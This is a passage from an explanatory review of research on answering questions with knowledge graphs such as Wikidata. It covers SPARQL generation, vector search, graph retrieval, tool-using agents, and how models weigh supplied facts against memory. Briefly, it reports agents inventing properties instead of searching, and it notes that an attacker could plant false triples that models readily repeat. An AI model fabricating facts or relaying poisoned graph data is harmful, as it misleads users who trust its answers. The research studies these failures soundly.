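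Walter and Bast attribute the drop to conventions in the older test sets, which a model can learn only from those sets' own training data. For example, a test set might count both the driver and the team as the winner of a race, so a query that returned only Prost would score lower. To check this, they had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, compare the two versions' queries for each question without seeing the reference query. On SimpleQuestions, it preferred the output of the version trained on logs in 47% of cases and the other in 28%. A language model is a fallible judge, but the result makes the explanation plausible. It also means that a low F1 on these sets doesn't always indicate a bad answer.

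The logs are also biased, since they only cover users of a service for people who write SPARQL. The largest group of near-duplicates is 165 questions about which film is listed under a given number in an outside database, which few people would ask a chatbot.

### What query writing costs

More recent accuracy figures come from the TEXT2SPARQL challenge of May 2026, a public competition in which eight entries answered 50 questions about DBpedia and 50 about a private company's graph whose documentation none of the teams had seen. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* that their system came first in every part. It scored 0.72 on the English DBpedia questions, against 0.61 for the runner-up, and 0.85 on the English company questions, against 0.64.

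*SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a system that finds similar questions with known queries, adds them to the prompt with a description of the graph, and calls the model a fixed number of times. In an earlier test of the system's parts, the example queries mattered most. A list of the graph's classes helped on a company graph but hardly at all on DBpedia, which the model had already learned about in training.

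Smeros and colleagues spent less than $3 on all their model calls in the competition, at most three cents a question. But the company graph had only 13 classes and 30 properties, and DBpedia uses readable identifiers such as "Republic_of_Montenegro", so neither task tests whether a system can find the right entry among Wikidata's numbered ones. GRISP works on Wikidata and took 3 to 15 seconds a question on a single consumer graphics card.

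A correct query gives an exact result, and anyone can run it again, so query writing is the best method for lists, counts and comparisons over the whole graph. It is much harder when a question describes several things without naming them, because the model has to write the query before it knows what they are. A query also returns only what the graph stores, so a missing triple leads to an empty result or a partial list that looks complete.

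### Searching by meaning

Vector search doesn't need a query at all. Software commonly compares the question's vector with an entry's by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

Here q is the question's vector, e is the entry's, and the result approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction.

This suits the Monaco question well. In the Wikidata Embedding Project, the text behind the 1986 race's vector should contain the circuit, the championship and the winner. The software can then replace the question's two hops with one search and read the "winner" property from the result. A race entry is also short enough to fit easily within the limit of the project's embedding model, which according to It's FOSS is 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

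But the other Monaco races have nearly the same text. WikiDP's copies of the entries for 1950 and 2014 give the same country, sport and circuit, and differ mainly in date, championship, winner and number of laps. An embedding turns all of this into one list of numbers, in which the year may have little effect. The 1986 race will probably be among the nearest entries but may not be the nearest.

Reranking deals with this by using a second model that processes the question together with the leading candidates and re-orders them. The model can detect a mismatch between 1986 in the question and 1985 in a candidate, which the vectors may have blurred. This requires an extra model call, so systems usually rerank only a handful of results. GRISP's reranker scores ten candidates in one pass. When Walter and Bast gave it only one candidate, F1 on QALD-10 fell from 0.40 to 0.32, which suggests that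 the top search result is often not the right one.

Vector search takes little computation when somebody asks a question, because it needs only the question's vector and a fast comparison. The heavy computation happens earlier, when the developers embed millions of entries, and again whenever the graph changes.

Even with reranking, however, vector search cannot count. Asked how many drivers have won at Monaco, it returns the ten or twenty closest entries, with no indication of whether the list is complete. It also struggles when the information needed is in separate entries. "Where was the director of *Pulp Fiction* born?" resembles the film's entry, but the birthplace is in Quentin Tarantino's entry, which may not resemble the question. Software can find the answer by searching for the film and following the "director" link to his entry, but this requires navigating the graph.

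### Copying the neighbourhood into the prompt

In graph retrieval, software starts from the entries that the question names, collects the triples around them, and puts those triples in the model's prompt. The model therefore doesn't handle identifiers or write a query.

The amount of data to search depends heavily on the starting point. A race has a small neighbourhood. WikiDP's copy of the 1986 Australian Grand Prix has 14 values under 12 properties, apart from two links to outside databases. But the Monaco question names the circuit, not the race. If the graph holds 70 races at that circuit with 14 values each, there are almost 1,000 triples within two hops, and only three of them are needed for the answer. A third hop, to the drivers and their careers, would add many thousands. The software also has to follow links backwards from the circuit to its races, because Wikidata stores the location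 on the race's entry. A program that reads only the circuit's own statements would find no races.

Systems therefore prune the triples they retrieve. If a question names two things, the software can keep only the paths that connect them, and here only one race connects the circuit to the 1986 championship. It can also score each triple by its similarity to the question and keep the best ones. "Winner" will score well against "who won", but "part of", which identifies the right race, may not. If the software drops it, the model receives 70 winners and no way to choose between them. Popular entries make pruning harder. Chenene and colleagues note that one step from a heavily linked entry can return thousands of neighbours, and they cite research showing that language models overlook evidence in long inputs.

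Retrieval needs no model call beyond what entity linking may use, so most of the added computation comes from the longer prompt. It works best when the question names the right entry and the answer is one hop away, as with a person's date of birth or a film's director. *GenSPARQL* (2026) points out that the model returns names in text, so software has to link them to entries again before using the answer in another query. Writing a query avoids this because the result already contains identifiers.

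### Exploring step by step

An agent looks something up, reads the result and decides what to do next, so it doesn't have to guess the right query or neighbourhood in advance. Think-on-Graph, published in 2024, is an early example that uses a language model. The model starts from the entities in the question, chooses which links to follow and keeps the most promising paths.

GRASP gives its agent functions for searching entries and properties, listing triples and running trial queries. For the Monaco question, the agent could search for the circuit, check which properties point to it, list a few races to see how Wikidata describes them, and then write a query. If the query returned a team as well as a driver, the agent would add a condition. GRISP, by contrast, can't revise its skeleton after writing it.

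Walter and Bast compared the two systems on Wikidata questions that both had attempted. GRASP used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a large commercial model from 2025, without training on the tests. GRISP used a model small enough to fit on one graphics card and trained it on pairs of questions and queries.

| Test set | GRISP, F1 | GRISP, seconds | GRASP, F1 | GRASP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | 0.80 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 21 |
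| QALD-7 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.76 | 17 |
| QALD-10 | 0.39 | 8.6 | 0.72 | 22 |
| SPINACH | 0.34 | 15 | 0.44 | 45 |

The trained system did better where it had thousands of similar examples to learn from. The agent did much better on the two QALD sets, which have only 100 and 412 training questions, but it took several times as long. GRASP also entered the 2026 competition, where it scored between 0.33 and 0.53. On the English company questions, it found 80% of the right answers on average, but under half of what it returned was correct.

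Agents also skip steps, and Walter and Bast found that GRASP's models tended to invent a property instead of searching for it, even after several failed queries. The search functions clearly helped when the models used them. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5 72B, F1 on QALD-10 rose from 0.44 when the agent could only run queries to 0.63 when it could also search and list triples. Functions for more elaborate searches didn't help consistently, because the models struggled to use them properly.

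Some agents that walk the graph have higher reported scores than these, but the scores aren't always comparable. Several agents start with the correct entries for the names in the question, so they skip entity linking. Their scoring can also be lenient. For GraphWalker, a 2026 system, the score is the highest word overlap between any of its answers and any correct answer. Walter and Bast reran it on 200 questions and got 0.89 by that measure, but 0.42 by their stricter one, on which GRISP scored 0.80.

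### Wikidata Search Traces

In October 2026, Chenene and colleagues tested whether the way an agent receives its results affects how far it gets. They froze a copy of Wikidata from February 2026, with about 48 million entries and 262 million facts, and wrote 13 functions that search for entries and properties by name, retrieve statements, references and descriptions, and list or count the links into and out of an entry. The software rejects any call with an identifier that appeared neither in the question nor in an earlier result, so a model can't explore with invented Q numbers.

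Models then used the same functions in two ways. With direct tool calls, a model requests one function at a time, and the software adds each result to the conversation, where it stays. In a Python session, the model writes short programs that call the functions and keep the results in variables, and it receives only what the programs print. For the Monaco question, a program could fetch every race at the circuit, discard those outside the 1986 championship and print one line, whereas a model using direct calls has to read the whole list.

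The test had 100 questions. Half name their subject and ask for one fact about it. The other half are multi-hop questions, built by starting from a known answer and hiding the names one at a time. In the Monaco example, "Circuit de Monaco" becomes a street circuit used for auto racing. The 1986 season becomes a season that included a certain Belgian race, and later steps replace that race's winner, Nigel Mansell, with clues about his career. After ten steps, the description uses 16 links. The written question asks how many laps the Monaco race had, and the answer is 78.

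At every step, the program that checks for a single match also made sure that removing any new clue would allow a second match. These questions would be very hard to turn into queries in one go, because a solver has to find the hidden venue, season and driver along the way.

| Model and interface | One fact, correct of 50 | Multi-hop, correct of 50 | Total of 100 | Multi-hop runs that reached the target | Graph calls per multi-hop run | Cost per question |
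|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Python session | 46 | 28 | 74 | 39 | 620 | $0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct calls | 40 | 20 | 60 | 27 | 45 | $0.025 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python session | 42 | 19 | 61 | 35 | 15,575 | $0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna, direct calls | 40 | 9 | 49 | 17 | 13 | $0.005 |
| GLM-5.3-flash, direct calls | 37 | 13 | 50 | 23 | 50 | $0.067 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, direct calls | 31 | 10 | 41 | 30 | 52 | $0.19 |

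The Python session raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 61 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and from 60 to 74 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that ran on a single graphics processor. Almost all of GPT-6 Luna's gain came on the multi-hop questions, where its score doubled.

The table also shows that the gain came from finding the right entry more often. A run "reached the target" if any of its calls touched the entry that the question describes, even if the final answer was wrong. GPT-6 Luna did so in 35 runs with Python and 17 without. Dividing correct answers by these runs gives 54% with Python and 53% without. For Qwen, the figures are 72% and 74%. So the models read the right entry about equally well with or without Python. Chenene and colleagues conclude that, for long searches, managing the retrieved evidence limits models more than their reasoning does.

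The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the interfaces also allowed very different amounts of searching. GPT-6 Luna made over a thousand times as many graph calls in the Python session as it did directly, while using a similar number of tokens. Direct calls might have done as well with the same number, although no model could read that many results in a conversation. The number of calls clearly doesn't explain everything, since Qwen made far fewer than GPT-6 Luna and answered more questions. The Python session also let the model pass selected evidence to a second model call for interpretation, and the team didn't test the session without this feature. Some of Qwen's gain may come from having fewer unanswered runs, since eight of its multi-hop runs with direct calls ended in an empty reply, compared with one unanswered run in the Python session.

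Only two models ran under both interfaces, once each, on 100 questions. If the runs were independent samples, a 12-point gain would have a standard error of about 7 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the models answered the same questions both times, and both improved. The evidence for an improvement is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, and the flagship models of late 2026 weren't tested, so the scores are weak evidence of the best an agent can do on Wikidata.

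The wording of the questions may also have lowered the models' scores. After the program checks the links, a language model turns them into prose. In the Monaco example, the links show that Mansell took part in Le Mans, an endurance race, and that Jos Verstappen competed in the same sport. The question describes Mansell only as a driver "from the same motorsport discipline as Jos Verstappen". A second model checked each question, but the team has no human estimate of how much meaning the rewriting loses.

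The agents also had an advantage that users can't give them, because they were told that every question had an answer in the frozen graph and that they should continue until they found it. Even then, GLM-5.3-flash and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite used up their turns or their budget of 50 cents a question in 16 and 20 of the 50 multi-hop runs, respectively. In ordinary use, an agent that has searched for a long time has to decide whether the fact is missing or it has looked in the wrong place, and this test didn't measure how well it would do that.

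## What does a language model do with the facts it is given?

A model that receives the triple about Prost's win at Monaco has probably memorised the result as well. The triple and the model's memory usually agree. When they don't, the answer depends on how well the model has memorised the fact, how the supplied version is worded and, above all, how the model is instructed to use that version.

A model's memory can interfere with the facts it is given even when it isn't answering a question. *OMNIA* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in knowledge graphs, describes a test in which a model had to turn 500 candidate triples into sentences. With a simple instruction, the model changed the meaning of 38 triples. When the instruction also told it to write each triple "as is", whether valid or not, it changed none.

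### The answer path

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested how models use triples from Wikidata. The study used 125 questions and six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all older than the flagship models of late 2026. Its 16 experiments had 30,841 trials in total, each one model's reply to one question under one set of conditions.

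Canedo left out the search step. Each question came with a correct SPARQL query. A program used the query to collect the answer path, then added genuine Wikidata facts about nearby entries, up to 50 triples in all. The experiments therefore show what models do with a particular set of triples (a subgraph), but not how often a real system would find the right ones.

One experiment kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced the other triples, in steps, with triples from an unrelated question. For the Monaco question, the experiment would keep the race's location, championship and winner, but replace facts about other races with facts about, for example, a Korean university. The F1 score hardly changed, even when all the other triples were replaced (a difference of 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031). The change was also only 0.015 on the 48 questions that the models couldn't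 answer without the graph, so the models' use of memory doesn't explain the small difference. Removing the answer path eliminated most of the improvement that the graph had provided.

This suggests that such a system benefits more from finding every triple on the answer path than from filtering out the rest. But the test was fairly easy. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so even the worst prompts were about half relevant. In the Monaco example of the previous section, only three of almost 1,000 triples within two hops are needed. Canedo ran this experiment on four of the six models and didn't test prompts that contained only part of the answer path.

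The order of the triples made almost no difference. Putting the answer path first instead of shuffling all the triples changed F1 by 0.006, and the result was much the same with 200 triples in the prompt.

The number of triples had no clear effect on the models' scores. On the 77 questions tested at all three sizes, the models scored 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and the differences were within the margin of error. Going from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by 0.007. The scores on the full set of questions at each size were 0.591, 0.737 and 0.649, but these are not comparable because the program skipped any question with too few triples to reach the target size, which left an easier set at 25.

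Readable property names probably improved the scores. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats. The five that gave each property's name in words scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The two that gave only Wikidata's P numbers scored 0.503 and 0.495, and almost all of the gap came from one-hop questions. To use "P166", a model must have learned that it means "award received". The two weaker formats also used a different syntax, so we can't be certain that the P numbers caused the gap, but adding names takes little effort.

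### Strict and permissive instructions

Canedo's strict prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples it had used. The permissive prompt told it to combine the triples with its own knowledge. Canedo paired each prompt with either the right subgraph or one from another question, and also tested the models without any triples.

| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt, F1 | Permissive prompt, F1 |
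|---|---|---|
| The right subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (under a plainer prompt) |

The plainer prompt in the last cell told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo did not run the permissive prompt without triples.

Under the strict prompt, the models scored close to zero unless they had the right facts, and a rephrased version of the instruction gave a similar result. Canedo attributes the lowest scores to models declining to answer, as instructed. A refusal gets the same F1 score of zero as a wrong answer, but a user who wants only facts from the graph would much rather have the refusal. The drawback is that the model also withholds answers it could have given correctly. When the prompt contains no facts, the gap between 0.035 and 0.299 measures this loss.

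It would be more useful to know how the strict prompt affects scores when the search has found the right triples, but the study can't settle this. Canedo warns against treating the apparent drop of about 0.05 in the table, from 0.627 to 0.579, as the effect of the strict prompt, because the result depends on how replies are scored. Replies to the strict prompt begin with the word "Answer", while replies to the permissive prompt are often free prose, which the scoring program has to read by a second method. The strict prompt scores 0.045 lower than the permissive one with that method switched on and 0.039 higher with it switched off, and both differences are statistically significant.

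The permissive column is easy to misread too. The models scored 0.627 with the right triples and 0.231 with unrelated ones, which looks as if the unrelated facts had suppressed nearly two-thirds of what the models knew. But exchanging one subgraph for the other does two things at once. It removes the facts that the model needed, and it adds facts that may distract the model from its memory. The score without any triples helps to separate these effects:

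loss of the right facts: 0.627 − 0.299 = 0.328

suppression by the unrelated facts: 0.299 − 0.231 = 0.068

About five-sixths of the drop therefore comes from losing the right facts, which would also happen with an empty prompt. Only the remaining sixth could be suppression, and that share is uncertain because the score of 0.299 comes from a different prompt.

The average also hides opposite results for different models. GPT-5 did better with unrelated triples than with none (0.387 against 0.334), and so did GPT-5 Mini (0.356 against 0.282). Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with unrelated triples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost nearly all of its score. Every model had the same change of prompt, so that change is unlikely to explain why their scores moved in different directions.

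The remaining 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. When given unrelated triples, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the others. A company's private graph holds mostly facts that a model doesn't already know, so a model that receives the wrong part of the graph usually cannot answer from memory. Canedo's wrong triples were only irrelevant, and an attacker who planted false ones could do more harm.

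### A finding that Canedo withdrew

In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, models seemed to do worse on long questions when given a graph, scoring 0.082 lower on three-hop questions and 0.338 lower on four-hop ones. Canedo took this to mean that triples in a prompt interfere with multi-hop reasoning.

In that comparison, the models with the graph had the strict prompt and could use only the triples, while those without it could answer from memory. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both conditions, the graph helped by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two, 0.268 at three and 0.147 at four. The last figure rests on 12 questions and isn't statistically significant, but it isn't negative, and Canedo retracts the original finding. The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use only the supplied facts looks pointless once those facts have been deleted from the prompt.

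Despite the retraction, a graph may still hurt in some cases. On the four-hop questions, models allowed to use their memory scored 0.545 without a graph and 0.425 with one under the permissive prompt. But the prompts differed here too, and the subgraph contained the complete answer to only four of the 12 questions.

Canedo's questions come from two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which gave opposite results.

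| Benchmark | Questions | Subgraphs with the complete answer | F1 with the graph | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 82 | 76 | 0.710 | 0.231 |
| QALD-10 | 43 | 16 | 0.270 | 0.427 |

On QALD-10, the models did better without the graph, but most of the benchmark's subgraphs lacked the complete answer. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope was buried, the entity linking picked the wrong Alexander, and the subgraph described Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model that may use only those triples can't answer. The instructions also seem to have differed again. Averaged over all 125 questions, the scores are about 0.56 with the graph, which fits the strict prompt, and 0.30 without it, which fits the plain prompt.

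Every question of one or two hops comes from LC-QuAD 2.0 and every longer one from QALD-10, so nobody can tell from these data whether the graph helped on short questions and hurt on long ones because of their length or because of something else about the benchmarks. QALD-10 questions have 7.7 correct answers on average, against 3.1 for LC-QuAD 2.0, and the models already knew more of them. The number of hops is also a rough measure of length, because Canedo counted the properties in each correct query. Only 11 of the 43 long queries are plain chains in which each step leads to the next, as from a film to its director to a birthplace. Ten others put several conditions on the same thing. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would need questions of every length from each benchmark.

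### When a supplied fact contradicts memory

The unrelated triples in Canedo's experiments mostly did not create knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt supplies one answer and the model's memory another. Researchers have mainly studied such conflicts with sentences and passages of text. Liu and Roth (2025) call the findings "seemingly contradictory" in their survey, *Conflicts in Texts*. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the supplied text about 96% of the time.

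Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies put models in different situations. Longpre's team replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, which looked out of place because the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false claim. According to Liu and Roth, Xie's team also found that models lean towards memory if they receive evidence for both answers.

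Jeripity Venkata tested the idea by giving five models false statements about 450 subjects. One was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", although Gus Trikonis directed that obscure film. A program made each statement by replacing the correct value with another value of the same Wikidata property, so the statements closely resemble what graph retrieval puts in a prompt.

When given only a false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates fell to 85% and 84% when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In that second situation, Claude switched to the false answer for 95% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, but for only 72% of those with the most. A model's memory is therefore least likely to stop it from repeating a graph's errors about obscure subjects, which are also the subjects for which people most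 need a graph.

Instructions had a far larger effect. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata showed the models the same false sentence with two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The open-weight models still gave it much more often, at 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. So strictly instructing a model to keep its answer to what the graph contains also makes it repeat the graph's mistakes.

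This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies, but models don't always follow such instructions fully. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used passages instead of single sentences, and questions with more than one defensible answer. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89% if the passage agreed with its memory, 72% if the passage made an implausible rival claim and 34% if the rival claim was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it still scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim than if the passage agreed with its memory.

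Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Larger models tended to give the true capital more often. But for Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often it gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and the Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on it more. A study that uses one prompt and one family of models can therefore find a preference for memory or for the prompt that doesn't hold for other prompts or models.

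*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cites evidence that a claim's apparent authority also systematically affects models' responses. If so, a model might rely more on a Wikidata statement when the software includes the statement's cited source, such as a national statistics office, than when it supplies only the triple.

### Altered graphs

Dell'Oro's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, tests the same conflict with actual graph retrieval. Dell'Oro took 1,462 questions from WebQSP, a set of web-search questions with matching graphs, and made four altered copies of each graph, replacing the right answer wherever it occurred. Three copies used slight, significant or comical changes. For example, Benjamin Franklin became Thomas Washington in the slight version, Yi Zhou in the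 significant one and Benjamjam Franklerford in the comical one. In the fourth copy, most answers became meaningless strings of eight characters.

Two existing systems then searched the graphs for paths that might lead to an answer. The software gave these paths to GPT-4.1 nano, told it to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths", and warned it that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible. The figures below are for the better system, Graph Constrained Reasoning, which supplied ten paths per question. Dell'Oro also tried Think-on-Graph, but the main comparison leaves it out because it found no path for 77% of the questions with the smaller model.

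| Graph | Followed the graph | Gave the original answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | (same answer) | 13% |
| Slight change | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Significant change | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Comical change | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Meaningless strings | 24% | 21% | 55% |

The strict instruction was much less effective here than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, partly because the search hadn't always found a correct path. Dell'Oro therefore separately examined the questions for which the prompt contained a correct path and the model had known the true answer beforehand. With slight, significant and comical changes to the graph, the model still gave the false graph's answer between 59% and 72% of the time. It gave the true answer in only 11% to 13% of cases. In the rest, which made up most of its failures to follow the graph, it gave neither answer, perhaps because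 it had picked a name from one of the other paths. Jeripity Venkata's models had only one sentence to read and no other names to confuse with the answer.

The comical names did about as well as the slight changes, which doesn't fit a simple rule that models resist implausible facts. But a name like Franklerford resembles the original, which may make it easier to match to the question. The meaningless strings did worst. They look somewhat like Wikidata's Q numbers, which suggests another reason to supply readable names along with the identifiers.

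Dell'Oro ran the full-size GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions. Its results were within about five points of the smaller model's with three of the four altered graphs, but it followed the meaningless strings more often, 41% of the time. Of 100 replies that the automatic scoring marked wrong when the model had no graph, 44 were acceptable but missing from the list of right answers, which was incomplete or out of date. The model therefore knew more of the answers than Dell'Oro assumes.

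### When the graph and a text disagree

Systems that search both web pages and a knowledge graph, as Google's AI Mode does, can give their language model two contradictory answers in the same prompt. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such conflicts, ConflictQA, in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. For each question, they collected correct triples and a correct passage based on Wikipedia. They made false triples by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, then had a language model write a Wikipedia-style passage from them. For each conflict, they gave the 12 models they tested one true source and one false source, and warned them that the evidence might be inconsistent.

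On 802 single-hop questions that could be answered from either the passage or the triples alone, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.90 when the two sources agreed. Its score fell to 0.68 when the passage was false and to 0.47 when the triples were false. All 12 models lost more from false triples than from false text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow short, explicit triples when they answer directly. The drop in F1 is partly due to hedging, because a reply that names both the right answer and the wrong one scores 0.67. But the share of GPT-5.1's replies that exactly matched the right answer also fell, from 87% to 32%, when the triples were false.

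The preference shifted when models reasoned at length before answering. Another 430 questions required the models to combine facts from both sources. On these, the scores of the three models designed for step-by-step reasoning fell more with false text than with false triples. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode lost 0.33 with false text and only 0.09 with false triples. Scores when the sources agreed differed between the two tests, so the losses aren't perfectly comparable.

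One question asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The benchmark attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon. The triple correctly gives his place of death as New York, while the false passage gives it as Los Angeles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it named both cities. When it reasoned step by step, it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed. Nixon's place of death is well known, so a model of that size had probably memorised it, but it didn't rule out Los Angeles either time.

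Asking a model to reason step by step can help or hurt, depending on which source is wrong. It increased the share of exactly correct answers for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but it led weaker models such as Qwen3-8B to make more errors when the text was false. Canedo, whose prompts contained only triples, found that the same kind of instruction lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions of two to four hops.

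The order of the evidence also matters more when sources conflict than it did in Canedo's tests. Putting the correct evidence before the false triples instead of after them changed Qwen3-8B's F1 by 0.20, but it changed the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by less than 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model first lists every answer that the evidence supports, briefly explains each, and then chooses among them. On the single-hop questions with false triples, this improved F1 for all six models they tested, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.54 to 0.63. With false text, five of the six did worse than when they answered directly, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

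## How much more accurate do answers become?

A graph raises accuracy when its facts correct answers that the model would have got wrong, and lowers it when they spoil answers that the model would have got right. The change in accuracy is therefore

a₁ − a₀ = fixed − spoiled

where a₀ is the share of questions the model answers correctly alone, a₁ is the share with the graph, and the right-hand side counts the answers that changed. The fixed share can't exceed 1 − a₀, so a model that already answers nine questions in ten has little to gain. Published gains run from nothing to almost 80 percentage points, mainly because the tests differ in how much the models already know and in whether the graph has the answers.

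### The same model with and without a graph

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) made one of the more careful comparisons on Wikidata in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*. They had GPT-4.1 write questions and matching SPARQL queries from small pieces of the graph, then ran the queries on a July 2025 copy of Wikidata to check the answers. Their test set, GTSQA, has 1,622 questions, about two-thirds of them multi-hop. One question in the paper asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild.

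GPT-5-mini answered 31.4% of these questions correctly from memory. Its score rose to 78.2% when it received 200 triples from SubgraphRAG, a program trained to score the triples around the entries mentioned in a question. Only 1.3% of those triples were needed for the answer, which fits Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples do little harm. Two agents that explored the graph step by step scored lower, at 53.0% and 41.7%, because they missed more of the necessary triples.

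The test favours the graph. The questions came from Wikidata, so every answer is in it. The researchers also gave each system the correct starting entries, so none had to do entity linking. On Mintaka, a set of human-written questions, GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% alone and 85.8% with SubgraphRAG. With another retriever, RoG, it scored only 79.7%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, also generated questions from Wikidata and tested models on 1,079 of them. GPT-4o scored 54.2% alone and about 60% with either of two graph agents. When the researchers gave it exactly the triples needed to answer each question, it scored 84.9%. The agents achieved only about a fifth of that improvement.

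In one medical test, by contrast, a knowledge graph made no clear difference to accuracy. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 150 to 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, drugs and genes, in two ways: software copied nearby triples into the prompt, or an agent wrote queries. Neither method changed any model's score by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

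In one test, researchers invented drugs and diseases, put the made-up facts into a graph and asked AI models multiple-choice questions about them. The models scored 21% to 23% alone, about what guessing among four options would give, and 99% to 100% with the graph.

The last column of the table gives the share of the model's errors that the graph removed, which is (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

| Test | Model | Alone | With graph facts | Errors removed |
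|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSQA, best retriever | GPT-5-mini | 31.4% | 78.2% | 68% |
| Mintaka, best retriever | GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 85.8% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues' questions, best agent | GPT-4o | 54.2% | 60.2% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues' questions, exact triples | GPT-4o | 54.2% | 84.9% | 67% |
| MedQA, agent | GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | none |
| Invented medical facts, agent | GPT-5.2 | 21.3% | 100% | 100% |

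### Do graphs help only with facts the model hasn't learned?

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph raises accuracy only if it supplies information the model lacks. They believe PrimeKG didn't help because its facts were already in the models' training data. To test this, they put 24 well-known textbook facts and 80 invented ones into the same graph. All four models answered every question about the textbook facts correctly without the graph, so it could not improve those scores. On the invented facts, the graph raised scores by 68 to 78 points.

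The second half of this result is convincing but not very surprising. A program that looked up the answers without a language model also scored 100%, so the test mostly shows that the lookup works. The researchers work for Samyama, whose graph database they used. The finding that graphs help with private data suits the company, though the finding that public graphs don't help is less flattering to it.

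The MedQA result is weaker evidence for the claim. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 29% of the questions wrong, yet the agent raised its score by only 1.4 points. If the model had made those errors because it didn't know facts in PrimeKG, the graph should have fixed many of them. The errors probably came from poor clinical reasoning, or PrimeKG didn't contain the decisive fact, or the agent didn't find it. The agent's queries returned something 82% of the time, but an exam question about a patient may need several facts and some judgement.

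GTSQA also shows that models don't necessarily learn public facts. Language models have almost certainly trained on much of Wikidata, which is public, but GPT-5-mini still couldn't answer two-thirds of the questions from memory. Canedo points out that the clinical result predicts a small benefit for Wikidata facts, whereas the graph helped a great deal on the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions. A model may not retain a fact it has seen, or may retain two facts but fail to combine them. The claim holds up better if it is about what the model can reliably produce rather than what its training data contained.

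### Do the gains survive stronger models?

For facts that models can learn, knowledge graphs improve accuracy less as the models get better. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the exact triples raised the score of LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, from 12% to 74%. GPT-4o gained half as much, 31 points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.0% without a graph, three points below GPT-4o with the best agent. A company that had built such an agent for GPT-4o could have gotten almost half of the agent's benefit by switching to GPT-4.1.

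On facts that no model could have learned, stronger models gain about as much accuracy as weaker ones. The gain on invented medical facts was between 75 and 79 points for all four models, from the smallest to GPT-5.2. A company's internal records are a practical example of such facts. *ENTLORE* (2026) tested eight models on questions about an organisation's documents. Without access to the documents, their average accuracy was under 1% on two of the three levels of difficulty and 8% on the other.

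None of these comparisons includes a flagship model of late 2026. Such models probably need less help with Mintaka's questions, but they may be better at finding the right triples when they have tools. Their gains on public facts could therefore be larger or smaller.

### Famous and obscure subjects

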